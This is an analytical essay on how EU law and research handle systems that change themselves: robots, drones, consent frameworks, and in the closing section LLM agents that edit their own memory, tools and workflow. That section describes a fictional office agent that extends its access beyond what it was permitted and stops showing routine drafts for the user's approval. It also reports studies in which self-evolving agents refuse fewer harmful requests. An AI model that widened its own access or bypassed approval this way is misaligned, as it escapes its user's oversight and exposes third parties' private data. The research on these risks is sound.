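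Many ordinary changes are hard to classify. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a program that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion and to analyse applicants' videos, it has probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether retraining the program on the last twelve months of applications, or changing the scoring weights through a settings page that the vendor supplied, would also count, though either could change who gets an interview.

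Schnurr observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broader definition allows more changes later, but it should also be harder to justify, because the provider has to show that the system will meet the requirements across the whole range of permitted changes. If assessors accept broad definitions on weak evidence, Article 43(4) could let systems change a great deal without being reassessed.

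The European Commission had not published its guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. He suggests that they cover changes to human oversight as well as to software. Under his suggestion, the pump that learns that its nurse usually agrees, and so replaces her approval with a chance to veto, might need a new assessment because of her reduced role alone, even if the doses stayed the same. Schnurr states that his views are his own, but his paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how strict the guidelines are.

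Even a well-drafted plan can miss effects on other systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates the risk of an operation and another uses that estimate to set alarms on the ward, with tighter thresholds for high-risk patients. The first program's maker recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. Some patients may then be reclassified as low-risk and get looser alarms, although nobody has changed the alarm program. This does not necessarily involve a substantial modification of either program.

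### Feedback loops

Under Article 15(4) of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence a system's later inputs.

Suppose an early-warning program directs nurses' checks on two wards where patients fall ill equally often. Because of a flaw in its training data, it sends 60 per cent of the checks to ward A. Nurses find problems in proportion to how often they check, so 60 per cent of the recorded problems come from ward A. When the program retrains on those records, its original split seems right. Retraining may also widen the gap. If the program weights each ward by the square of its share of recorded problems, ward A gets 69 per cent of the checks after one round of retraining and 84 per cent after two.

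This does not show up in the program's own records, so somebody has to check patients whom it did not select. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, also allows organisations that use high-risk systems to look for such biases by processing sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, but does not require them to look. Article 15(4) is useful against bias, but a loop can weaken people's control without producing biased outputs, as the pump's loop does.

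### Postponed dates and older systems

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists itself, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until those dates, people who work with self-changing systems cannot rely on these rules.

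Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay outside the rules unless their designs change significantly. The Omnibus does not specify whether a system can change its own design. A company might sell a learning system in 2027 that has taught itself to work quite differently by 2029. The company could argue that the design always included the ability to learn and so has not changed. A regulator could reply that an exemption for unchanged designs should not cover a system that now works so differently. The regulator's reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, but until someone settles the question, companies have some incentive to release very flexible systems early. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the designs change.

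### Machinery that evolves

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It is unusually direct about machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic".

The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale from the way the machine is intended to evolve. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. In effect, the law requires a permitted range of change, which the machine's own controls enforce.

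The machine must also not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. A strict reading of this rule could forbid almost any learning that affects movement, since a heavy machine can hurt someone in many ways. But the Regulation requires manufacturers only to come as close as they can when the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet. How much learning this allows will probably depend on technical standards and the first legal disputes.

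An independent body must take part in assessing machine learning that ensures a safety function. For example, if a robot uses self-evolving software to decide when to stop for a person, the manufacturer alone cannot approve that software. This requirement does not apply if the robot uses a fixed sensor to stop and only learns which corridor is quickest.

The Regulation's definition of a substantial modification is narrower than the AI Act's. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The change must also require either guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. If a robot learned to film patients, that would not be a substantial modification under this definition, even if the patients objected, because filming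 does not make the robot more likely to hurt anyone.

A person who carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment, unless they are a non-professional changing their own machine for their own use. But when a machine modifies itself, it is not clear that any person has carried out the modification. The best reading may be that the manufacturer broke the rules at the start by selling a machine that could make hazardous changes. The manufacturer would then be responsible, but it is less clear who would have to arrange a new assessment.

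The Digital Omnibus also moved machinery largely outside the AI Act. By 2 August 2028, new rules under the Machinery Regulation must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. Those rules need not reflect Article 43(4), so machinery will apparently keep its own test for when a change needs a new assessment.

Similarly, in civil aviation, the Omnibus extends the Commission's duty to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components. Because this duty falls on the Commission, those detailed rules have to set out what an airline or drone operator must do when an aircraft's software relearns something in service.

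### A hospital robot learns routes, then a new task

A fictional hospital robot that carries meals and linen shows how the rules apply together. A fixed sensor stops it whenever someone comes too close, and a learning program chooses its routes. The manufacturer has defined its task as delivery and its movement space as the corridors of two floors. In this example, all the postponed rules now apply.

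In its first month, the robot learns to avoid a corridor that is crowded at visiting time. The manufacturer foresaw this kind of learning and assessed it, so the Machinery Regulation requires nothing new. The AI Act's rules on substantial modification do not apply directly to the robot as machinery. The route program is probably not a safety component in the AI Act's sense, because the Omnibus excludes software that serves only efficiency or convenience. But the exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger people, so the program would be a safety component if a bad route could send the robot down a staircase.

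Next, the robot finds that a ramp is quicker than the lift. The ramp is inside its movement space, but the manufacturer assumed that it would always take the lift. With a tall load of linen, the robot could tip over on the ramp, and making it safe would require a wider base. Taking the ramp therefore meets the definition of a substantial modification, so the robot needs a new conformity assessment. A detour through a busier children's ward on the same floors might also increase the risk of a collision, but if the existing sensor could deal with that risk, the detour would not meet the definition.

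Then the hospital wants the robot to check on patients at night and alert a nurse if someone seems to be deteriorating. The robot may need no new parts for this, but missing a patient who has stopped breathing is far more serious than delivering a cold meal. The TAS Functionality Node points out that two systems with the same design may still need different regulation if they have different functions.

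The new job lies outside the robot's defined task, so the Machinery Regulation requires the control system to prevent it until someone defines and assesses the task again. The robot's software may now also be a medical device, and if medical device law requires an outside assessment, the AI Act classes the software as high-risk. Because the hospital changed the software's purpose, it then becomes the provider and has to arrange a conformity assessment. The Omnibus requires the original manufacturer to help with documents, known failures and technical access, unless the manufacturer clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Many manufacturers may well specify this, and the hospital would then have to arrange the assessment without their help.

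According to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, it is unclear how the AI Act and European medical device law together treat devices that keep learning after release, such as software that recognises illness. The AI Act makes an exception for changes determined in advance, but a hospital would be unwise to assume that this also settles the question under medical device law.

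Finally, suppose nobody asks for the new job. Nurses thank the robot when it happens to stop beside a patient who needs help, and its program treats the thanks as a sign of success. Over several months, it learns to look for such patients. The AI Act's rule on purpose is awkward to apply here, because the intended purpose depends on what the provider intends, and neither the manufacturer nor the hospital intended anything new. Schnurr makes a similar point about general-purpose software agents, whose effective purpose may emerge from their own behaviour. The Machinery Regulation handles this case better because it also restricts what the machine actually does.

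| What the robot learns | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A quicker route that the manufacturer planned for | No new assessment | No direct rule on the change |
| A ramp on which it might tip over | New assessment, but unclear who must arrange it | No direct rule on the change |
| Night checks, at the hospital's request | Blocked until someone redefines and assesses the task | New assessment if the software becomes a high-risk medical device, with the hospital as provider |
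| Night checks that nobody requested | Controls should have prevented them | Unclear, because nobody changed the intended purpose |

### Safety rules and the power to decide

The manufacturer plans the changes, an outside body sometimes checks the plan, and the hospital may become a provider. None of the rules on planned changes gives the nurses and others who work beside the robot a right to refuse its new route. Nor do they give that right to a doctor whose software changes under an FDA plan. The plan protects the doctor's patients, but the FDA and the manufacturer have the power to approve changes.

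Some of the rules support people's own decisions. Where relevant, the Machinery Regulation requires a self-evolving machine to communicate its planned actions, and the reasons for them, in a way that operators can understand. A nurse could then object in advance or clear a corridor. But the rule covers planned actions and doesn't mention planned changes to the machine itself. The robot might announce every evening that it is going to ward 4 without mentioning that it used to go to ward 3. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system's instructions for use must describe any changes that the provider determined in advance, which helps a hospital decide whether to buy the system.

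The rules on intervention mostly serve safety. Autonomous mobile machinery must, where relevant, have a function that lets a supervisor monitor it remotely, and it cannot operate when that function is off. Through this function, the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. If the robot keeps waking patients by passing their rooms at five in the morning, the supervisor can use the function to stop it but not to reschedule it for seven. This restriction is sensible because someone giving detailed orders from another building could easily cause an accident. The hospital could still let staff change the timetable by other means, but the Regulation does not require it to.

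Similarly, the requirement that people can correct a machine at all times covers only corrections that keep it safe, so a nurse could not rely on it to reverse a robot's harmless but irritating habit. Records of the machine's safety decisions must remain available for a year, but "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance when an authority asks. That provision gives the nurse no right to see why the robot stopped in front of a patient's door.

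The AI Act gives more room for judgement. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A nurse could use this power to reject an alert about a particular patient. This is a real power to decide, but its purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it concerns the system's outputs more than its adaptation. Ignoring each new kind of alert would give the nurse less control than being able to keep the old kind.

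The Machinery Regulation's exception for non-professionals may be the clearest protection of a person's freedom to change a machine. Someone who substantially modifies a machine at home, for their own use, does not have to act as its manufacturer, so they can adapt their robot to unusual uses without first preparing a technical file. The exception also leaves them with little protection from their own mistakes, which makes it one of the few places where these rules put a person's choice ahead of their safety.

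Manufacturers can reasonably reply that product law is meant to keep dangerous products off the market, and that a hospital that wants a veto over updates can put one in its contract. If every ward could refuse changes, the manufacturer would have to maintain dozens of versions, and a serious fault might remain wherever someone had refused the repair. This is a good argument against a veto over safety repairs, but a weaker one against a veto over a new timetable or a new job for the system, where waiting usually does little harm. A contract also helps only those who can negotiate one, which is easier for a large hospital than for a nurse or a small care home.

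### Oversight duties and what people can do

Article 14 assumes that a suitably designed system will leave people able to oversee it. Evidence on over-reliance and on attention to quiet displays gives reason to doubt this. If overseers routinely fail, the duty may do harm by making a system look better controlled than it is. The overseer may also take the blame for mistakes that few people would have caught.

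One reply is that these failures show what Article 14 requires rather than counting against it. The Article makes providers responsible for designing systems that people can oversee effectively, and it expressly mentions automation bias. A system that people cannot oversee effectively would therefore breach the Article, and the provider could not use the presence of a human in the control room as an excuse. The Machinery Regulation supports this reading, since it directs manufacturers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. The reply is strong in principle, but it depends on authorities testing whether people can oversee a system in practice. The criticism is right if authorities check only for a stop button and a paragraph about automation bias.

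Another reply is to train the overseers. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's general duty on AI literacy is much weaker. Since the Omnibus, organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Training also goes out of date quickly if a system changes itself, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires anyone to test the overseers again after a planned change. One could argue that this duty is implied because oversight has to remain effective throughout the system's use, but it would be better to state it in the law.

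Such a test can be simple. Before the robot starts its night checks, the hospital could plant mistakes in a simulation, such as a missed patient or a false alert, and see whether the nurses notice. If they catch 14 out of 14, the hospital can be about 95 per cent confident that they would catch at least 80 per cent of mistakes like these, by the same reasoning as for the drone's failure-free hours (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). The result would apply only to those kinds of mistakes, and the nurses may have been more alert than usual because they knew about the test. After the robot next relearns how to recognise a patient in trouble, the hospital would need to repeat the test with 14 new mistakes.

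## Consent and influence for people who do not operate the system

People who are affected by a system but don't operate it can influence it mainly by agreeing to it or refusing it, or through someone who represents them. A hospital can test whether its nurses notice a night robot's mistakes, but the sleeping patients have no controls to practise with, and neither do the villagers beside the reed bed.

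### The argument from consent

According to the TAS Functionality Node, people consent to a technology because they are adequately informed about its function and have seen how reliably it performs. If the function changes, that information is out of date and the record of reliability belongs to an earlier version, which is also why naïve trust fails. The original consent may therefore not cover what the system does now.

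A person's consent to a system might still cover it after it changes its own functions, because people can consent to things that vary. A patient who agrees to an operation, for example, lets the surgeon decide exactly where to cut. *Artificial Intelligence in Biomedicine* applies similar reasoning to self-learning software and finds no reason to exempt it from the ordinary rules of consent. Patients can consent to its involvement as long as the doctor keeps direct control of the final decision.

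This is fairly convincing for software that only advises a doctor, who can reject strange advice, but less so for a machine that acts on the patient's body. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, make the same distinction. Doctors do not usually have to tell patients which technologies informed a recommendation, but patients may need to know about the risks of a learning system that helps to deliver treatment. A surgical robot, for example, could suddenly lose an ability or develop a bias after release.

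Hatherley and Sparrow add that the manufacturer may be unable to state the risks of the version that will treat a patient. As with the drone's failure-free hours, a machine that relearns after every 50 patients may never treat enough people with one version to show that a complication is rare.

A patient who changes hospitals can also encounter a different system if each copy learns from local patients. Manufacturers can sometimes keep the copies identical by training them all on data from every hospital. Identical copies are easier to describe on a consent form, but a model that suits most patients may lead to worse treatment for a minority than a locally trained one would.

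### When to ask again

Consent is more workable if people are asked again only when a change meets two conditions. The change must fall outside the variation they have already accepted, and it must alter what the system does to them, what risks it poses to them or what it learns about them enough that they might reasonably give a different answer. If they were asked after every change, they would soon learn to agree without reading.

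| Affected person | Existing agreement probably covers | Needs a fresh answer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy patient | Adjusting the beam because the patient has lost weight | Lowering one risk by raising another |
| Villager under a drone | A new route with no homes in view | A thermal camera that shows gardens after dark |
| Care-home resident | A robot bringing lunch by another corridor | The robot starting to record what the resident eats |

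An improvement can still require a patient's consent. Suppose a radiotherapy machine used to cause lasting skin damage in 4 per cent of patients and bladder damage in 1 per cent. After relearning, it causes skin damage in 1 per cent and bladder damage in 2 per cent. A patient who dreads incontinence might prefer the old version or a different treatment, even though the total has fallen from 5 to 3 per cent. An engineer who looked only at the total would miss this reason to ask for consent.

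The patient may also have a view on whether the machine learns from their data. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* points out that continuous learning mixes research with ordinary care, which matters to patients who fear becoming research subjects during a routine examination. A clinic could ask for consent to treatment and to learning separately, so that patients can refuse to contribute data and still be treated.

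The villagers are harder to ask, and the drone's operator never had their agreement. If 200 people live by the lake and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that everybody agrees is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Requiring unanimous consent would let one person stop most surveys. It would be more practical to let the village decide collectively whether to allow the thermal camera, and to let each household exclude its own garden. A walker who passes through once would still have no say, so the drone should avoid recording anyone who cannot be asked.

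A care-home resident can be asked for consent, but cannot easily leave if the answer is ignored. A relative may have signed the consent form for a resident with dementia, but the resident can still show that they do not want something. The stakeholders who wrote rules for ALMI, an assistive robot described in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), used "lack of human assent" as a practical stand-in for autonomy. A robot that records meals could stop when a resident covers the plate, even if a relative had consented. Staff would then have to find out whether the resident was objecting to the recording or only to the food.

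*Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* proposes replacing the single signature with continuous disclosure and consent that people can update as the use of their data changes. This would help people who have time to follow the updates. Patients who don't could agree in advance to a permitted range of changes to the machine, and the clinic would contact them only before a change outside that range.

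### Hard and soft ethics

People may want more influence than a yes-or-no choice allows. Most designs that offer this start from Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, which is what law and established norms require, and soft ethics, which covers the choices they leave open. In a hospital waiting room, for example, hard ethics forbids staff to read a patient's test results aloud to strangers, while soft ethics covers whether a patient would let an older person go first.

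The classification matters because designers treat hard ethics as fixed and soft ethics as open to trade-offs. If the law permits a thermal camera, a villager's objection to it is soft, and a drone may weigh it against battery life. The same objection becomes hard, and can no longer be traded off, if a new law bans filming homes at night. People with little bargaining power therefore have a good reason to want their most important interests in the hard category. Informed consent to medical treatment is already in that category, so software that negotiates about soft preferences cannot replace it.

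### Connector, Mediator and auditor

Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2024), in *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems*, propose placing two pieces of software between a person and a self-adaptive system. The person has full control of the first, the Connector, which stores a model of their soft ethics and negotiates on their behalf. The second, the Mediator, sits between the Connector and the system. It checks hard ethics and looks for a compromise between what the person wants, what the law requires and what the system needs to provide its service. A neutral outside auditor, such as a state-authorised body, checks that all the parts work properly, especially the Mediator.

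Boltz and colleagues apply the design to DAiSY, a research project on robot-assisted triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. Suppose Maria arrives with a sprained wrist. She can register with the robot or queue for a nurse, and she chooses the robot because it is quicker. Through her Connector, she limits the use of her data and says she will let elderly patients with similar needs go first. The robot takes her vital signs, and the triage system gives her a priority.

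The Mediator now has to decide how to handle Maria's offer. Maria, Ben, Chloe and 85-year-old Edith are waiting in that order with similar needs, and each consultation takes 10 minutes. If Maria and Edith swap places, Maria waits 30 minutes longer and nobody else is delayed. If Edith goes in ahead of Maria instead, Maria, Ben and Chloe each wait 10 minutes longer, although Ben and Chloe offered nothing. The Mediator can consult other patients' models, so it could detect this difference and choose the swap. It should also refuse the offer if Maria's fingers have gone numb and she needs urgent care.

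Maria's Connector then gives her the outcome and an explanation. Her doctor also has a Connector, which holds preferences about matters such as overtime and the use of productivity figures. An ethics committee acts as the auditor.

If the hospital later adds software that listens for signs of illness in patients' voices, the Mediator has to adapt. If it needs a decision that Maria has never made, the Connector may ask her. Such changes can affect every part of the design, and Boltz and colleagues expect each part to adapt itself in response. They present the design as a vision and have not built it. They list who would own and operate the Connector and Mediator among the unsolved problems.

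### Preferences that change during use

A Connector needs a way to keep its model of a person up to date. Autili and colleagues argue that self-adaptive systems should treat ethical preferences as requirements to monitor, negotiate and revise during operation. They also argue that these preferences differ from ordinary incomplete requirements. Even a clearly stated preference, such as "respect the villagers' privacy", has no single correct interpretation.

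Designers would therefore write what Autili and colleagues call "ethical meta-requirements", which set out how a system gathers, represents, updates and enforces preferences. For the reed bed, these might be:

- ask the village every spring which cameras it accepts;
- let any household exclude its garden at any time;
- keep a disputed camera off until a person settles the dispute;
- never trade a legal limit for a preference.

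Much of the villagers' influence would depend on these procedures. If the drone instead estimated opinion from complaints, 10 complaints from 200 people could look like 95 per cent approval, even if most villagers did not know where to complain. Autili and colleagues recognise that who takes part, and who represents those who can't, affects whether the result is fair. They also ask how a system could learn from feedback without letting anyone manipulate it, but leave both questions to future research.

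Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, built a negotiation between people's preferences. In their example, a robot in a shopping mall is taking Alice, who has a small child and is in a hurry, to the toilets when Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask for the pharmacy. Both have ranked possible reasons for giving someone priority, from 1 to 5.

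| Reason for priority | Applies to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small child | Alice | 4 | 5 |
| Urgency | Alice | 3 | 3 |
| Old age | Bob | 2 | 4 |

The robot argues for both Alice and Bob. It first judges Bob's claim by Alice's ranks. His age scores 2 and her own reasons score 4 + 3 = 7, so her side rejects the claim. The robot then puts forward one of Alice's reasons, her child, and judges it by Bob's ranks. Her child scores 5 and his age scores 4, so his side accepts the reason and the robot stays with Alice.

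The researchers simulated 10 fictional users in 90 combinations. Every result matched the one they had worked out by hand, and each decision took 1 to 2 seconds. This shows that the software follows its rules, but not that real people would accept the outcomes.

Reichert and colleagues leave strategic behaviour, such as lying about what one values, to later work. Suppose that Bob has the robot and Alice interrupts. If Bob ranks the reasons honestly, he gives the robot up. If he instead ranks old age at 5 and everything else at 1, Alice's two reasons together score only 2, and the sides cannot agree. The robot then applies a default such as first come, first served, and Bob keeps it. The robot checks some claims, for example by scanning a boarding pass when someone says they are about to miss a flight, but it has no such check on what a person values.

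### Turning values into rules that engineers can test

Other researchers turn values into explicit rules before a system runs. Each of these SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules has a default response and a list of exceptions. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine for a robot that helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre, including one that applies during exercise sessions.

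| Situation | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| The patient is not exercising | Shows the next exercise after 1 minute |
| Unless they did fewer repetitions than expected | Encourages them |
| Unless it has already encouraged them | Asks on its screen how they are and what they would like |
| Unless the exercise has caused a physical problem | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse |

If several exceptions apply, the robot follows the last one. An engineer can therefore set up any combination and check the response. The rule partly protects patients from nagging, because after encouraging them once, the robot has to ask what they want.

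De Sanctis and colleagues built separate software to enforce the rules and tested it in simulation and on a real robot, where it caused negligible delay. Operators can add or remove rules while the system is in use. This helps them respond to a patient's wishes, but it also means a busy centre can easily remove the rule that patients be asked what they want. Patients therefore also need some say over who may edit the rules.

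*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) shows how people who do not operate a system can lose their say in what it does. In its example, a network of body sensors monitors a patient's health and adapts when the patient changes their consent. The patient narrows their consent from full to partial monitoring while the system is tracking them outdoors. Software that checks the rules found that the new consent required the tracking to stop, while another rule required it to continue.

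Two experts in software requirements then negotiated with the system's engineer, who explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. They agreed to make the data anonymous, change how the system transmits it, and remove the rule that restricted outdoor tracking. No patient took part. This was a preliminary design exercise, so nobody lost any privacy, and it was useful to find the conflict before release. But a patient who asked for less tracking would have received anonymous tracking instead. That patient might have objected to being tracked at all, and it is hard to send an ambulance to the right person using anonymous data.

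### A board for a swarm

People can also exert influence as a group, through an institution with formal powers. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for robot swarms. Before anyone designs a swarm, its developers would present the idea to a group that might include community representatives, lawyers and environmental groups. The group could reject it. If the project went ahead, people from the group and the design team would assess its ethical risks together, and again once the design was complete.

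A governance board would then oversee the swarm in use. It would include representatives of the affected groups, the head of the operating team and at least one independent expert, who would chair it. The board could require changes and would have direct access to the swarm's data. It would monitor the swarm closely during a probationary period, relax its oversight if few surprises occurred, and return the swarm to probation after a serious accident. For a swarm that learns, a large change in behaviour should also restart probation, so that closer monitoring resumes before anyone is injured.

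Winfield and colleagues illustrate the proposal with four fictional swarms. One is a group of firefighting drones that might put out a barbecue or a controlled burn. They suggest that firefighters approve each intervention or that people mark safe fires in an app. Approval by firefighters seems better, because the app protects only people who know about the drones and remember to use it.

Another swarm consists of trillions of tiny robots that doctors inject once to watch for cancer and treat it over many years. Patients cannot keep consenting to something that acts continuously inside them. Winfield and colleagues therefore want a form of consent that patients can revise, and a "stop and clear" command in case they withdraw it. The command would have to work extremely well, because clearing 99 per cent of a trillion robots would still leave 10 billion.

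The framework is untested, and its developers knew of no commercial robot swarm in use when they wrote. A board can also overlook a minority, much as a village vote can. But its members would know about changes and have the power to stop them, which negotiating software does not guarantee to affected people.

### Can software speak for a person?

Boltz and colleagues envision people and systems reacting to change "without requiring explicit awareness, formal approvals, or concerns about the consequences". This is hard to reconcile with the argument from consent, since people cannot consent to a change they do not know about. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, where they call for informed consent in the triage room and want people to understand how a decision took their values into account.

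On the most charitable reading, people shouldn't have to attend to every change, provided they can find out about it and step in. This is reasonable because someone in pain in a waiting room does not want to study a software update, and people often act through representatives. A client who instructs a lawyer still exercises agency, as long as they can choose the lawyer, learn what the lawyer has done and dismiss them.

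A Connector can work in the same way. Suppose Maria has told hers never to allow recordings of her voice. When the hospital introduces voice analysis, the Connector refuses it for her, and she can keep thinking about her wrist. But if she has never considered the subject, and the Connector infers from her age and earlier choices that she would not mind, then it has made the decision for her, even if the guess is right.

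This suggests that a Connector should accept a new kind of intrusion only on explicit instructions, but may refuse one provisionally on weaker evidence. Maria can usually change a refusal to a yes later, but she cannot undo a recording that others have heard. The rule needs an exception for emergencies, when refusing may be more dangerous.

The Connector could also learn to treat silence as consent. Boltz and colleagues want it to track changes in a person's values and correct its model. Suppose Maria has given way to an older patient once and declined once, so the Connector estimates a 1 in 2 chance that she wants to give way. On her next eight visits it gives way for her, she says nothing, and it counts each silence as a yes. It now has 9 yeses out of 10, although she has made only two decisions and may have been silent because she didn't know it was giving way for her.

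Counting only explicit choices would prevent this. The Connector could also show Maria her instructions separately from its guesses, and check old instructions with her before relying on them. Any change to how it represents her should need her approval, because otherwise she would need protection from the Connector itself.

Who supplies the software also matters. In the triage example, Maria's Connector is part of the hospital's robot. A hospital short of doctors would benefit if its Connectors encouraged patients to give up their places, and Maria could hardly tell whether hers did. An auditor might detect such encouragement across thousands of patients. A Connector on her own phone would be easier to trust, although its maker might have other interests.

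Even Connectors that represented people perfectly would sometimes conflict. A doctor's Connector may decline overtime while a patient's requests treatment tonight, and a model of either person can't determine which should prevail. The hospital has to decide, and someone there should be answerable for the decision. Boltz and colleagues want a fallback for when negotiation fails, which may mean using the system very little or blocking it. That fallback is useful to patients only if they can still get care. Maria can refuse the robot and queue for a nurse, but few people in pain will do that if the robot takes 10 minutes and the nurse's queue takes two hours.

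## Software agents that rewrite their own tools, memory and instructions

A Connector would change by revising what it had stored about a person. Many software agents already change themselves in much the same way. A software agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions, such as searching files or sending emails. It can change its own behavior within seconds and at almost no cost, often by writing a few sentences of ordinary English.

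### How an agent changes without retraining

A language model's internal settings usually stay fixed after release, but its behaviour also depends on the text it receives. When an agent starts a task, the software around the model gathers the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of its tools, any relevant memories and the task itself, and passes them all to the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the effect of memory as

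y = π([x; M(x)]),

where x is the task, M(x) is the memories that the software retrieves for it, π is the model and y is its output. If M(x) changes, the same model can respond differently to the same task. The agent then passes the same-situation test even though nobody has retrained anything.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways an agent can change itself. It can retrain its own model or, without changing the model, store memories, write tools for later use, or alter its workflow, which is the sequence of steps it follows and how several copies of the model divide those steps. Some agents can also edit their standing instructions. An edited instruction works like a memory retrieved for every task, so one sentence can affect everything the agent does.

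*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 683 papers, breaks self-change into steps. The agent acts, receives feedback, proposes updates, selects one or none, and commits any selected update. This resembles the MAPE-K loop, but in a self-adaptive drone the managing system is separate from the managed one. In a software agent, the same language model often does the work, judges how well it went and writes the update, so a misunderstanding of what the user wants can affect all three.

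### A month in an office

Suppose Priya answers customers' questions for a small furniture company. On the first day, she tells her agent, "Read my email and calendar, draft replies for me to approve, and book my meetings." The agent sends each reply after she approves it. Over the next month, it makes five changes to itself.

| Day | Change | Reason | Does her permission still describe what it does? |
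|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stores a memory to put the delivery date first | Priya moved the date there twice | Yes |
| 9 | Writes a tool that finds a customer's earlier emails | Drafts improve | Yes |
| 16 | Extends the tool to the company's shared drive | Delivery records are there | No, she allowed email and calendar |
| 23 | Edits "show Priya drafts" to "show Priya unusual drafts" | She approved 60 routine drafts in a row without changes | No, she no longer approves every reply |
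| 29 | Adds a second copy of the model to check routine replies | Mistakes fall | No, software now does her checking |

On day 16, the agent stops matching what she gave it permission to do, although all she could notice that day is that the drafts got better. Nothing stops the tool from reading the shared drive, because her login already has access. She is more likely to notice the change on day 23, when her queue of drafts shrinks, but by then the agent has been reading the drive for a week.

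The drive also holds her colleagues' notes about customers. On day 30, the agent writes a letter offering a customer more time to pay "in view of your illness". The customer had mentioned the illness only to the accounts department, and nobody read the letter before it went out.

Each change had a sensible reason, but the small steps added up, as they did with the drone that gradually filmed the footpath. Chen and colleagues point out that an update's success shows that it is useful but does not give the agent permission to use it more widely. They also distinguish permission to store information from permission to let it influence a later decision. The accounts department was entitled to keep its note, and Priya's agent might have been entitled to read it, but nobody had agreed that the note could influence a letter to the customer.

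### Safety before and after self-change

Researchers have mostly measured self-change by giving agents harmful requests before and after it. Shao and colleagues call unintended harmful change "misevolution".

| Study | What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues | Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
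| Zhao and colleagues | Memory (GPT-4o) | Harmful web tasks carried out | 37% | 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Memory (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) | Harmful web tasks carried out | 17% | 23% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Memory (GPT-4o) | Harmful household instructions carried out | 21.2% | 29.0% |

In the first test, the agent spent three rounds on software problems and saved strategies from its attempts. When given those strategies, it carried out 20.6 per cent of harmful requests, up from 0.6 per cent. In another quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

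The workflow result suggests that people can miss a bad change when they read it. An automatic search for better coding performance replaced a single step with three independent attempts and a step that chose among them. This change looks harmless and probably is for ordinary work, but the choosing step could favour a more detailed answer, which could do more harm when the request was harmful.

Zhao and colleagues gave agents only memories of harmless tasks, and safety still got worse in all 21 comparisons (seven models on three tests). To check whether longer inputs alone could explain this, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 38 per cent of the harmful web tasks with the extra instructions and 51 per cent with the memories, so the content of the memories mattered. They attribute this to memories of completed tasks showing an agent how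 to get things done but rarely when to refuse. Retrieving more of these memories made safety worse. Storing memories of refusals improved safety, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

Part of the decline may come from agents becoming more competent. Zhao and colleagues examined cases that had gone from safe to unsafe and found that in some, the agent had merely learned the right output format from its memory, so it could now finish a harmful task it had previously failed to complete. These made up 0 to 39 per cent of the cases examined, depending on the model and test.

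Change can also be abrupt. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds. It seemed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Each test had only ten questions, so this is weak evidence of how often such collapses happen, but it suggests that one rewarded mistake can be enough to cause one.

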